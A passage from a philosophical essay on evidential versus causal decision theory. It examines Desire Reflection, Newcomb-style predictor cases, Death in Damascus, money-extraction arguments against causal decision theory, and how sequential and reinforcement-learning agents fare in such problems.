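In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius proposes a principle he calls Desire Reflection. Under it, the value an agent now gives something should equal the average of the values she might give it later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She can still prefer bananas today while knowing that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. But she shouldn't want a banana for tomorrow's lunch if she knows that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for it.

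His argument against EDT needs only Weak Desire Reflection, which forbids violations that come merely from updating on new evidence. Suppose a friend started with your beliefs and utilities, and has since learned something he isn't allowed to tell you. You should follow his advice, and Arntzenius thinks you should treat your better-informed future self the same way.

Mary faces a small version of Newcomb's problem. Box B holds $1, and box A holds $10 if a 90% reliable predictor expected her to take only A, and otherwise nothing. So

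V(A only) = 0.9 × $10 = $9

V(both) = 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2

She types her choice into a computer, and someone carries it out an hour later. During that hour she sees what is in the boxes, but by then she isn't certain what she typed. Whatever she sees, she will hope that she typed "both", since that pays $1 more. If she is 99% sure beforehand that she will take only box A, her values are as follows.

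| | Value now | Expected value after she sees the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| V(A only) | $9.00 | $8.92 |
| V(both) | $2.00 | $9.92 |
| U(A only) | $8.92 | $8.92 |
| U(both) | $9.92 | $9.92 |

CDT satisfies the principle because it weights circumstances by their unconditional probabilities. Mary now gives the $10 a probability of 89.2%. She expects that looking will raise this to 100% with probability 89.2% or lower it to 0% with probability 10.8%, so the average of her possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, is also 89.2%. If an act and a circumstance together determine the outcome, the causal values must average out in the same way.

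Conditional probabilities needn't do this. The probability of the $10 given that she takes both boxes is 10% now, but the expected later value of that probability is 89.2%. If she predicted her own choice differently, the numbers in the right-hand column would change, but taking both boxes would still be $1 ahead there.

Arntzenius argues that the trouble would arise even without Mary's poor memory. She could be equally unsure of her act at both times, or the choice could be Rosie's, if Mary shares a bank account with Rosie and doesn't know what Rosie did. He uses a choice already made because, if the choice were still to come, EDT and CDT would agree about it once the box's contents were known.

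An evidentialist can answer that the principle is too strong. In *Desire Reflection*, Schwarz imagines that Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. If she buys it, she has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If she doesn't, an administrative error still gives her a 0.01% chance. Buying is worth $499 and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she should buy. Later she learns whether she won but can't remember whether she bought a ticket. Whether she won or lost, she hopes that she didn't buy one, because she would then be $1 richer. She violates Arntzenius's principle, but she has done nothing irrational, and a causal agent would have bought the ticket too.

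Schwarz suggests a weaker principle, which EDT satisfies. If Mary supposes that she will later value an act at some amount, then on that supposition she should already value it at that amount. In the two-box problem, suppose she takes both boxes and will later value this at $11. That can only happen if box A holds the $10, so on that supposition taking both is already worth $11 to her.

A causalist could reply that buying a ticket raises Mary's chance of winning, while her choice of boxes doesn't affect what is in them. If Arntzenius limited his principle to evidence about things the act can't affect, it would no longer apply to the lottery but would still count against EDT. But the restricted principle comes close to assuming that an agent should hold fixed whatever she can't influence, which evidentialists reject in Newcomb's problem. They do need to explain why that assumption is wrong.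 Schwarz himself later wrote that friends of EDT need to explain what is wrong with a closely related principle about preferences.

### Signalling to a demon

In Weatherson's signalling game, someone tosses a fair coin and shows the result to the agent but not to a demon. The agent announces "Up" or "Down", and the demon then guesses how the coin landed. There is no fee and no box to look into. The agent's payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows.

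| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

The demon wants to guess correctly. Before the game he forecasts the agent's strategy (what she will announce on heads and what on tails), and he is almost never wrong. If he expects the same announcement either way, he learns nothing from hearing it, so he tosses a coin of his own to choose his guess. He does the same if her announcement surprises him.

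On heads, every theory recommends Up, because it pays at least 40 and Down pays nothing. The demon knows this. On tails, her expected return depends on what he forecast for tails.

| Announcement on tails | He forecast Up | He forecast Down |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 34 | 40 |
| Down | 22 | 44 |

If he forecast Up, he guesses at random, which gives the averages in the left column. If he forecast Down, he takes Up as a sign of heads and Down as a sign of tails, and guesses accordingly.

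An evidential agent compares 34 with 44 and announces Down on tails. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, for an average of 42. For the causal side, Weatherson uses a theory that Gallow defended in 2020, which works like Chloe's rule about the wealth a choice creates. The loss from Up is 22 − 34 = −12 and the loss from Down is 40 − 44 = −4, so the rule recommends Up. Someone who follows it announces Up whatever the coin shows, so the demon always guesses at random. She averages

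(40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127

The argument from wealth implies that this result should refute EDT. But the causal agent, who ends up richer overall, does worse on tails, where the theories disagree. She averages 34 there, while the evidential agent averages 44. She makes up the difference on heads, where both agents announce Up but she averages 220 and the evidential agent averages 40. The evidential agent's Up reveals that the coin landed heads, because the demon knows that she would have announced Down on tails.

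Neither EDT nor Gallow's rule requires the agent to have any view about which announcement she will make. Both need only her belief that the demon foresees her strategy, including that she would announce Up on heads. The standard causal formula does need a self-prediction. If m is her probability, on tails, that the demon forecast Up, then

U(Up) = 40 − 6m

U(Down) = 44 − 22m

Up is better if m is above 25%. Since the demon is nearly always right, m is close to her own probability of announcing Up on tails. CDT therefore recommends whichever announcement she is already confident she will make. So two causal agents can follow the same formula and both predict themselves correctly, yet one averages 127 and the other 42.

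Other causalists give different answers. According to Weatherson, the theories of Arntzenius and Johan Gustafsson agree with EDT here, those of Jack Spencer and Melissa Fusco permit either announcement, and Joyce's answer depends on the agent's prediction of her own choice when she starts deliberating. The average of 127 therefore applies to one family of causal theories rather than to CDT in general.

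Weatherson argues that Ahmed's objection to Newcomb Coin Toss doesn't apply to this game, because the agents have the same beliefs when they see tails. All of them believe that they would have announced Up on heads and that the demon foresaw it. But if they know which theories they follow, the evidential agent is nearly sure that the demon forecast Down for tails, while the follower of Gallow's rule is nearly sure that he forecast Up. Exchanging these beliefs wouldn't change either theory's advice, so this difference, unlike the one in Newcomb Coin Toss, doesn't explain why the agents choose differently.

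The game becomes more like Viewcomb if we let the agent pay not to see the coin, and suppose that the demon foresees this too. Without seeing it, she would average 127 from Up and 11 from Down. A reflective evidential agent expects to average only 42 if she looks, so she would pay up to 85 not to look. If she wrongly expected to announce Up on tails, she would look at the coin without paying and average 42.

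Weatherson doesn't think his game refutes EDT. If we replace the payoff of 400 with any positive x, both agents choose as before. The evidential agent averages 42 regardless of x, and the follower of Gallow's rule averages (108 + x)/4, which is higher only if x is above 60. So which theory's follower ends up richer depends on a payoff that can occur only on heads and has no bearing on the choice the theories disagree about.

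He concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use the argument from wealth, since it favours EDT in Newcomb's problem but Gallow's theory in this game. It also gives no reason to adopt Gallow's theory, whose followers do worse in Newcomb's problem. In his view, average wealth shows which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, whereas EDT and Gallow's theory both evaluate an act by what may happen from the point of choice onward. He leaves open whether the argument works for theories on which an agent should follow the policy she would have adopted at the start.

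### Paying for more bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a case with no predictor. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. On heads they will free their prisoner, John, and on tails they will torture him. A device then shows him a red or green light in each of two rounds. The light is red with probability 90% on tails and 10% on heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it is sure to show red in any later round. The kidnappers erase his memory after each decision.

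John sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is. He is certain that he makes the same decision every time he sees red, and he cares much more about avoiding torture than about a dollar. According to CDT, he should keep his money, because paying can't change how the coin landed.

Under EDT, he should pay. If he doesn't pay, he never pays, so the red light is good evidence of tails. But if he pays, he always pays, so this may be the second round and the light may be red only because he rigged it. Counting 2,000 such prisoners shows the effect, assuming the coin lands tails for exactly half and the lights' frequencies match their probabilities.

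| Policy on seeing red | Red lights seen by prisoners due for torture | Red lights seen by prisoners due for release | Share due for torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |
| Always pay | 1,890 | 290 | 86.7% |

Paying adds 90 red lights to each group, so each red light is slightly weaker evidence of torture. But the kidnappers still torture 1,000 of the 2,000 prisoners, and those who pay lose about $1.09 on average. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that the argument from wealth counts against EDT here, and that evidential agents don't do better in any good sense.

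An evidentialist might answer that the average should cover decisions made with the same information, as Ahmed suggested for Newcomb's problem. John chooses after seeing a red light, and a smaller share of red lights come before torture for prisoners who pay than for those who don't. But this average counts a prisoner twice if he sees red twice, and the payers improve it only by giving themselves extra red lights. It is hard to see why John should care about that ratio when his chance of torture at the start is 50% whatever his policy.

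The case depends on John's self-prediction, but it doesn't require him to predict which decision he will make. Paying is good news only because it is evidence that he also pays in the other round. If he were sure that he hadn't paid in the other round, a red light would indicate torture with probability 90% whether or not he paid now, so EDT would recommend keeping the dollar.

The case also depends on how someone should reason when he doesn't know which round he is in. On one minority view, John's evidence is only that he sees red at least once. The probability of torture is then about 84% whether or not he pays, so EDT advises against paying. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this problem by making the light bright in one round and dim in the other, and using a second coin to decide the order. The two rounds then never look the same to John, and they say all the major views give the 90% and 86.7%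 above. For readers who think memory loss is a failure of rationality, they replace John's two rounds with a pair of twins who are sure to choose alike.

Isaacs and Levinstein consider this case worse for EDT than one very similar to Viewcomb, in which the predictor also foresees whether the agent will pay. In that case, the fee protects her from a later choice that she now thinks is bad. No later choice depends on whether John pays, so paying the dollar only makes the bad news less informative.

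Isaacs and Levinstein also discuss some possible defences. Ahmed holds that a theory is like an ostrich if it tells people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine, and EDT doesn't recommend such pills. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pills but don't think the label matters. They grant that requiring acts to be ratifiable would probably stop John from paying, but they distrust the requirement because it sometimes rules out every option.

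They say that the tickle defence can't help either, since the condition of the light depends on what John actually did, not on his motives. This is right if he is certain that he always decides the same way, because refusing now would then prove that he never pays. They add that the case still works without complete certainty. But the tickle defence is stronger in that version. If John knows his motives well enough to tell how he probably chose in the other round, paying now may give him little further evidence about the light, and EDT could then favour keeping his dollar.

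## Pricing the cost of mistaken self-prediction

John pays his dollar even though he is right about how he decides, while other agents lose money because they are wrong about what they will do. We can tell these losses apart by comparing how much an agent would pay for a stake in her own winnings with the stake's average payout.

### A price schedule for Newcomb's problem

Suppose a causal agent is about to two-box but assigns probability p to one-boxing. With a 90% accurate predictor, she values two-boxing, as before, at $101,000 + $800,000p.

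| Self-prediction of one-boxing (p) | Causal value of two-boxing | Average return | Overvaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $101,000 | $101,000 | $0 |
| 10% | $181,000 | $101,000 | $80,000 |
| 50% | $501,000 | $101,000 | $400,000 |
| 90% | $821,000 | $101,000 | $720,000 |

Every percentage point she wrongly gives to one-boxing adds $8,000 to the value. This costs her nothing until someone charges her to play. If she had to pay $500,000 for her seat just before choosing, then at p = 50% she would pay, expect a profit of $1,000, and lose $399,000 on average. At p = 90% she would pay $820,000 and lose $719,000. (These values exceed the earlier ones for tomorrow's ticket by $1,000p, because here she counts on taking the extra $1,000 whatever happens.)

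A causal agent who always two-boxes can only err by being too optimistic, but an evidential agent can be too pessimistic. She cannot make this mistake at the moment of choice, because one-boxing is then worth $900,000 to her whatever she expects of herself. Suppose, though, that she is nearly sure she will two-box tomorrow. She then values an entry ticket at about $101,000 and refuses to pay $500,000 for it. In fact she would one-box and win $900,000 on average, so refusing costs her an average of $400,000. If she already held a ticket, she would sell it for $102,000.

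Her loss is easy to miss because she keeps her money and only forgoes a profit. Averaging over the people who played would leave her out.

### A gap that accurate self-prediction leaves open

Correcting the self-prediction removes both of these losses, but not the loss in Death in Damascus, where the man in equilibrium gives each city a probability of 50% and a causal value of 5 but receives only 1 on average.

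Suppose he does go to Aleppo half the time. His self-prediction is then accurate, and so is his belief that Aleppo is in the book half the time. He has no false belief to correct, and he could even work out that his chance of survival is 10% by combining the probability of each act with his chance of surviving if he performs it.

For an agent with accurate self-predictions, the gap between causal value and average return is

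Σ P(A) U(A) − Σ P(A) V(A) = Σ P(A) Σ [P(K) − P(K|A)] u(A,K)

where the inner sum runs over the circumstances and the others over the acts. If she is certain of her act, P(K|A) equals P(K) and the gap is zero. A causal agent can be certain that she will two-box in Newcomb's problem, but the man in Damascus can't be certain of either city and still follow CDT.

Arbital puts a price on this gap with a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if the man survives. He chooses a city and decides whether to buy the ticket at the same moment. If the book is always right, the ticket always loses. If the book is right 90% of the time, the ticket returns $1.10 on average, so a bookie would have to charge more than that to profit, and he could. A man who goes to Aleppo after thinking he was only 20% likely to go there gives himself a 74% chance of surviving and would pay up to $8.14. In equilibrium he would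 still pay up to $5.50. So $2.64 of the possible $7.04 overcharge comes from his mistaken self-prediction, and the other $4.40 remains after he corrects it.

A causalist can reply that U measures what an act would bring about, given what the agent believes about things outside her control, and was never meant to forecast anyone's winnings. That is a fair account of U. But an agent who follows CDT spends money according to U, so she still loses money to the bookie.

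### Dicing with Death

In his 2014 article *Dicing with Death*, Ahmed gives the man a third option. For a small fee d, a merchant will toss a coin to decide where he goes. Death may have foreseen that the man would accept, but not how the coin would land, so the man survives half the time and the toss is worth 5 − d under either theory. If he follows evidential decision theory, he expects only 1 from choosing a city himself, so he will pay any fee below 4.

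A causal man won't pay at all. The proof, which Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, reproduces, is short. If x is his probability that Damascus is in the book, then

U(Aleppo) = 10x

U(Damascus) = 10(1 − x)

These add up to 10, so whatever he predicts he will do, at least one city is worth 5 or more, which is better than 5 − d. Even if he were sure he would accept the toss, and so thought either city equally likely to be in the book, he would value going straight to either one at 5, with no fee to pay.

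In Newcomb's problem, causalists excuse two-boxers' poverty by pointing out that one-boxers find more full boxes. They can't easily excuse this loss the same way. If Death picks a city at random for people who accept the toss, those people find Aleppo in the book half the time, as causal agents at equilibrium do, and neither entry is a better opportunity than the other. Whichever city is in the book, people who toss survive half the time, compared with one time in ten for people who choose for themselves. "Choosing for oneself" covers two acts, and one of them, going to the city that isn't in the book, always beats the toss, as a causalist may object. But people who follow CDT do that only 10% of the time.

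Lu accepts that causal agents would do badly here, if the case is coherent and they can't randomize for free, but says they are just unlucky in the situation they face. He compares two goalkeepers who each save 99% of penalties. A kicker has a device that randomizes the direction of his shot but leaves a small scar on his hand. The first goalkeeper watches the kicker until the last moment, so the kicker should obviously use the device against him. The second picks a side as soon as the kicker walks onto the pitch, then shuts his eyes. Lu thinks the device is useless against the second goalkeeper, and suspects that people who want to pay for the coin are imagining the first.

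That may explain part of the intuition. But if the second goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary penalties and can't predict the device, kickers who use it score half the time and the rest score 1% of the time. Both sides agree that the device doesn't affect which way he dives, but they disagree about whether the kicker should care about his record anyway.

Lu also doubts that Death could predict so well. Death might simulate the man's deliberation, but Lu argues that the simulation would reach the same 50–50 equilibrium, from which the man himself can't tell what he will do. Lu seems to me to confuse what the man can know with what Death can know. Someone who knew more about the man's brain might be able to see what breaks the tie. Death doesn't need to be very accurate, either. If he is right with probability a about people who choose for themselves, they average 10(1 − a), so the toss is worth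 any fee below 10a − 5, which is still 1 at 60% accuracy.

Schwarz takes up the same point in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. He asks separately whether Death can foresee the coin and whether he can foresee how an undecided man's tie will break. If Death is never wrong about what he can foresee, the averages are:

| What Death can foresee | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
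| Neither | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how the tie breaks | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

By this calculation, CDT wins in two cases and loses in one. The two wins are less impressive than they look, because they depend on the causal agent having a tie-breaker that carries no penalty and that Death can't foresee. An evidential agent who could use the same tie-breaker would do so, and would also average 5.

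Schwarz denies that CDT recommends staying undecided in the third case, the one Ahmed needs. If Death can foresee how the tie will break, being undecided means certain death, while each city still looks worth 5. Indecision is therefore not an equilibrium, and the case has no other equilibrium. Schwarz finds this "a little awkward" but not absurd. Suppose the man had to give up his arms to toss the coin. If he were sure that he would do so, going straight to Aleppo would offer the same chance of survival, and he would keep his arms.

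He adds that one could still rank the man's possible states of mind by how good each looks to him when he is in it, and that deciding to toss ranks highest. A causalist who adopted this ranking would pay the merchant. But when an agent is certain of her act, this measure gives the act its evidential value, so the ranking relies on EDT exactly where CDT gives no answer.

In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) leaves out the fee and defends indifference to the coin. If the man goes to Aleppo, his objective chance of dying is either 0 or 1, depending on which city the book names. With the coin, it is one half. The coin is as likely to raise his chance of dying as to lower it, so he has no reason to want it. This argument holds as long as the man thinks both entries are equally likely. But if the book is right 90% of the time, nine in ten men who choose a city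 were heading for certain death and would have been safer with the coin.

### Two boxes for a dollar each

The man in Damascus passes up a gain. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a causal agent who hands over money that he could have kept. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, so whichever box he buys, his average return is

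0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

He can decline and lose nothing, which is what EDT recommends.

CDT recommends buying. Let p1 and p2 be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first box or the second, and p0 his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box holds money with probability p0 + p2 and the second with probability p0 + p1. Because p0, p1 and p2 add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p0, which is at least 1. At least one box is therefore at least 50% likely to hold the $3, and buying it looks worth at least

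0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

The argument assumes nothing about how the buyer predicts his own choice. To calculate exact figures, we also need an assumption about the seller's errors. Suppose that when she is wrong, she is equally likely to have predicted either of the two options he doesn't take. If he gives probability b to buying a particular box, that box contains money with probability 0.875 − 0.625b, and buying it has an expected value of $1.625 − $1.875b.

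| Expects to buy first box | Expects to buy second box | Expects to decline | U(first) | U(second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0% | −$0.23 | $1.61 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | $0.13 | $1.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | $0.69 | $0.69 |
| 1% | 1% | 98% | $1.61 | $1.61 |

The surer he is that he will decline, the better both boxes look. He reaches equilibrium only when he is 50% confident that he will buy each box. If he then buys each one half the time, his confidence exactly matches his behavior, but he still loses 25 cents a round. Armendt's rule of thumb for unstable problems is to stop deliberating and pick one of the tied options. Following it here would lose him 25 cents each time, because declining isn't one of the tied options.

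We can now separate the two sources of overvaluation in all three problems. The first column is for a two-boxer who thinks she is 50% likely to one-box, a man who goes to Aleppo after giving himself a 20% chance of going, and a buyer who takes the second box after giving that a 1% chance.

| Problem | Value with the mistaken self-prediction | Value with an accurate one | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
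| Newcomb's problem | $501,000 | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| Death in Damascus | 7.40 | 5 | 1 |
| The seller's boxes | $1.61 | $0.69 | −$0.25 |

Mistaken self-prediction causes the drop from the first figure to the second, but the drop from the second to the third would remain even if the buyer predicted his choices correctly. Better self-knowledge lowers his expectations without changing how much he loses.

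The causalist can't blame unequal opportunities either. People who decline usually leave two full boxes behind, so they have better opportunities than people who buy, but they don't use them. They end up richer only because they keep their dollar, which every buyer could also have done.

### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will bring the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to stay away if the buyer pays her 20 cents. A buyer who follows causal decision theory and can predict his own choice expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays. He could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers call a set of deals that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

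If he wrongly expected to decline on Tuesday, he would refuse Monday's offer, buy a box after all, and lose an average of 25 cents. His mistake about himself accounts for 5 cents of that loss. He would lose the other 20 cents even if he predicted his choice correctly, because he follows CDT on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an agent who used EDT on Monday but knew that he would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday.

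Solomon explains why the purchase looks different on the two days. CDT values a future act like any other future event, using probabilities conditional on its happening, but it values present options using unconditional probabilities. So on Monday, buying a box on Tuesday looks like a loss of 25 cents, but on Tuesday, buying at least one of the boxes looks like a gain of at least 50 cents.

EDT has reversals too, since an evidential agent who plans to one-box will two-box once she sees the money. Oesterheld and Conitzer think her reversal is easier to defend than their buyer's, because she learns something in between, while their buyer learns nothing between Monday and Tuesday. A causalist may answer that the choice is up to him on Tuesday, which it wasn't on Monday, and that this is just the sort of change that matters in CDT. That may be right, but a causalist who says this should be careful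 about holding Eva's fee against EDT, since Eva at least sees a light before her preference changes.

### Can the seller predict him?

The buyer would be safe if nobody could predict him better than chance, but the seller needs only a small advantage. If she can tell which box he will buy with probability 1/2 + ε, she can put any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε) in the other box and profit on average. At 55% accuracy, the upper limit is about $2.22. If she puts in $2.10, some box always looks to him worth at least 5 cents more than its price, yet he loses 5.5 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller with his source code can predict him perfectly.

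If the buyer chose a box by tossing a coin, and the seller couldn't foresee the result, he would earn 50 cents a round. She could respond by watching him and emptying both boxes if he tossed one. Tossing would then cause him to lose his dollar, so even a buyer who follows causal decision theory would choose a box himself.

They add that CDT allows a buyer to break ties alphabetically, which makes him easy to exploit. But a buyer who knows he has this habit is sure that he will buy the first box, so the second looks better to him and there is no tie to break. The exploited buyer therefore loses only because he mispredicts his own choice. An example in which the buyer loses without any mistake would need a seller who can foresee how a truly undecided buyer will choose, which is the ability Schwarz asked about in Death's case.

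One could also dismiss such cases as outside CDT's proper scope. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect few people to accept this reply, because their offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantages.

### Changing the theory

Other causalists might keep two-boxing and change another part of their theory. Requiring the chosen act to be ratifiable doesn't help, because the buyer has no ratifiable act. Once he has decided to buy one box, the other looks better, and once he has decided to buy neither, both look full.

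He could instead do on Tuesday whatever he would have committed himself to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the 20 cents, but he would still lose money if the seller offered the boxes without an earlier stage. The rule also makes choices depend on trivial details. Suppose a predictor scans an agent on Friday and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she happened to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the rule might require her to evaluate her options from Thursday, when committing to one-boxing could still affect the scan, and she would one-box as a result.

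Solomon himself proposes risk aversion, which he applies to a problem called the Frustrater. The agent can take an envelope with $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. If the predictor expected her to take a particular box, he put the $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. At least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more, so ordinary CDT never recommends the envelope. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and his mistakes are split evenly between the other two options, people who take a box average $7.50.

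A risk-averse agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Solomon finds that if she squares each such probability, there is an equilibrium in which she is about 85% likely to take the envelope. He concludes that the intuition in favour of taking it reflects risk aversion, which causalists can accept or reject as irrational. He grants that risk aversion doesn't help with Ahmed's coin, because every option there is equally risky.

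Risk aversion doesn't help much with the seller's boxes either. Under the same squaring rule, a box that holds money with probability m is worth 3m² − 1 dollars, which equals the value of declining when m is about 58%. With the error pattern used above, the buyer gives each box a probability of about 48% and declining a probability of only 5%. If he acts with those frequencies, his average loss falls from 25 cents to about 24. A stronger aversion to risk would reduce his loss further.

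In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells introduce the Frustrater. They reject the principle behind the usual argument for two-boxing, that an act is rational if it does better in every circumstance, but defend two-boxing on other grounds. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the Frustrater with Newcomb's problem to show how hard it is to defend both two-boxing and taking the envelope.

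In the modification that Oesterheld and Conitzer treat most favourably, the buyer has several probability distributions instead of one and judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it. If one distribution gives the first box a 25% chance of holding money, and another gives the second box a 25% chance, each box is worth −$0.25 at worst, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem he still two-boxes, because doing so gains him an extra $1,000 under every distribution. Under the same rule, the man in Damascus would pay for the toss. If his distributions range from 90% for Aleppo to 90% for Damascus, each city is worth 1 at worst and the toss is worth 5 − d.

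This pessimistic rule would be an attractive compromise, except that it protects the buyer's dollar only as long as he doesn't work out what it will lead him to do. If he always declines and knows it, he should be 75% sure that the seller foresaw this and filled both boxes. That rules out any distribution on which a box is probably empty. Buying either box then has an expected gain of at least 0.75 × $3 − $1 = $1.25, so he once again wants to buy.

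## Testing the comparison with agents that act repeatedly

A buyer who remembers his purchases doesn't have to work out what his theory will lead him to do, because he can look at his record. After a hundred purchases he will know how often he bought each box, how often the seller correctly predicted his choice, and that he has lost about $25. Wells rules this out by erasing the agent's memory between rounds. If she could remember, she might use her record to improve the probabilities in her calculations, or she might stop calculating and repeat whichever act has paid best.

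Suppose a causal agent in Newcomb's problem starts out 50% confident that she will one-box, but always two-boxes. A simple way for her to learn from her record is to add one imaginary round of each act and use the resulting frequencies as her probabilities. She then gives one-boxing a probability of 1/10 after eight rounds and 1/100 after 98. With the 90% predictor, her causal value for two-boxing falls from $501,000 to $181,000 and then to $109,000, close to the $101,000 she actually averages. She will no longer overpay by much to play, but she still two-boxes. A record also doesn't help the buyer if he keeps following CDT, because CDT tells him to buy a box whatever he expects himself to do.

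A record also has gaps, since someone who always two-boxes never sees what follows one-boxing. She has to rely on the description of the problem or sometimes act at random. Random acts can mislead her if the predictor doesn't foresee them.

### Evidence from the next act or from the whole policy

In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter define versions of both theories for an agent who acts, observes something, and acts again. Her policy π says what she does after every possible history. Her model μ gives probabilities to hidden facts, such as the contents of a box, to her observations, and to her own acts. If h is the history so far, a her next act and e what she observes next, the three versions are

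Next act: V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a) [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Whole policy: V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, a, π) [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Causal: V(h, a) = Σ μ(e | h, do(a)) [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where V(h, a, e) is the value of carrying on with π. The notation do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, treats the act as set from outside, so that it gives no evidence about its own causes. Each version requires a policy whose acts the agent would still prefer when she came to perform them.

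All three versions let her learn from her past acts, but they differ in how they treat her future acts. In the next-act version, she uses her policy to work out what she will gain later, but doesn't treat her later acts as evidence until she is about to perform them. In the whole-policy version, she treats them as evidence now. The causal theory doesn't split into two such versions, because later interventions give her no evidence about the present, and Everitt, Leike and Hutter prove that conditioning on them makes no difference.

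One of their examples is Viewcomb without the fee. The predictor is 99% accurate, and the model assigns the million a probability of 50% whether or not the agent looks.

| Policy | Next act | Whole policy | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
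| Don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

An evidential agent knows that she will two-box if she looks, so the first row isn't available to her. Under the next-act version, looking is no evidence about the box, so she expects to see the million half the time. Under the whole-policy version, she counts as someone who will two-box, and such people find the million only 1% of the time.

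Both versions tell her not to look, but they disagree if not looking costs enough. At a price of $600,000, not looking and then one-boxing is worth $390,000. The next-act agent looks, because she values looking at $501,000, while the whole-policy agent pays not to look. If the predictor is as good as the model assumes, the agent who looks averages $11,000. She overvalues looking because her model still treats both later acts as equally likely, even though she has worked out that she will two-box. Everitt, Leike and Hutter accept that an agent's model and policy will differ somewhat, since the model must leave some doubt about every act. If it left only a little doubt about two-boxing after a look, the two evidential versions would nearly agree.

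The choice of version also matters for Eva in Newcomb Coin Toss. If she reasons from the next act and her model assigns each later act a probability of 50%, she values looking at the light at about −$388 and paying the fee at −$1,000. She therefore looks, buys the box, and averages −$2,000. She pays the fee only if her model assigns a probability above about 69% to buying the box after looking. Wells's reflective agent is nearly certain that she will buy, so either version gives his result.

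The causal version can go wrong in the same way. In another example, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she two-boxes. Signing guarantees a full box and is worth $700,000, compared with $501,000 for refusing, so a causal agent signs. But the $501,000 again assumes a 50% chance of the million. If the contract cost $600,000, she would refuse, two-box, and average $11,000, though an accurate self-prediction would have made her sign.

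Everitt, Leike and Hutter give an example in which the two evidential versions choose differently. A parasite makes people want to pet kittens. The agent can see a doctor, which lowers utility by 4 and removes any parasite, or risk an illness that lowers utility by 10. Under the next-act version, skipping the doctor has a value of −4.3, so the agent goes. Under the whole-policy version, the value is −3.5, so the agent stays away, supposedly because an agent who wouldn't pet a kitten is probably healthy. But the versions differ here only because of an idle second act, which the agent performs when no kitten appears and which the model gives a probability of 50%. Conditioning on a policy that includes this act halves the weight of histories without a kitten, and only infected agents have such histories. Without the idle act, the whole-policy value of skipping the doctor is −5.1 and both agents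 go.

### Repeating what has paid

A reinforcement-learning program can do without a decision theory. It keeps an estimate Q(A) of the reward from each act A, and after performing A and receiving reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way towards r:

Q(A) ← (1 − β) Q(A) + βr

The program mostly performs the act with the highest estimate and occasionally explores the others. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem correctly predicts 90% of the program's acts of each kind, including the exploratory ones, the estimates approach $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. These are the evidential values, so the program learns to one-box although nothing in it represents evidence about the prediction. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports a similar result, in which standard learning programs, run without modification on Newcomb's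 problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, learned the acts with the highest expected utility.

The argument fails if the predictor responds to something other than the act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies a predictor who knows the program's policy, meaning its current probability of each act, but not which act will result. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing. If the program one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p.

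| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Average after one-boxing | Average after two-boxing | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 5.1 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 14.9 | 9.95 |

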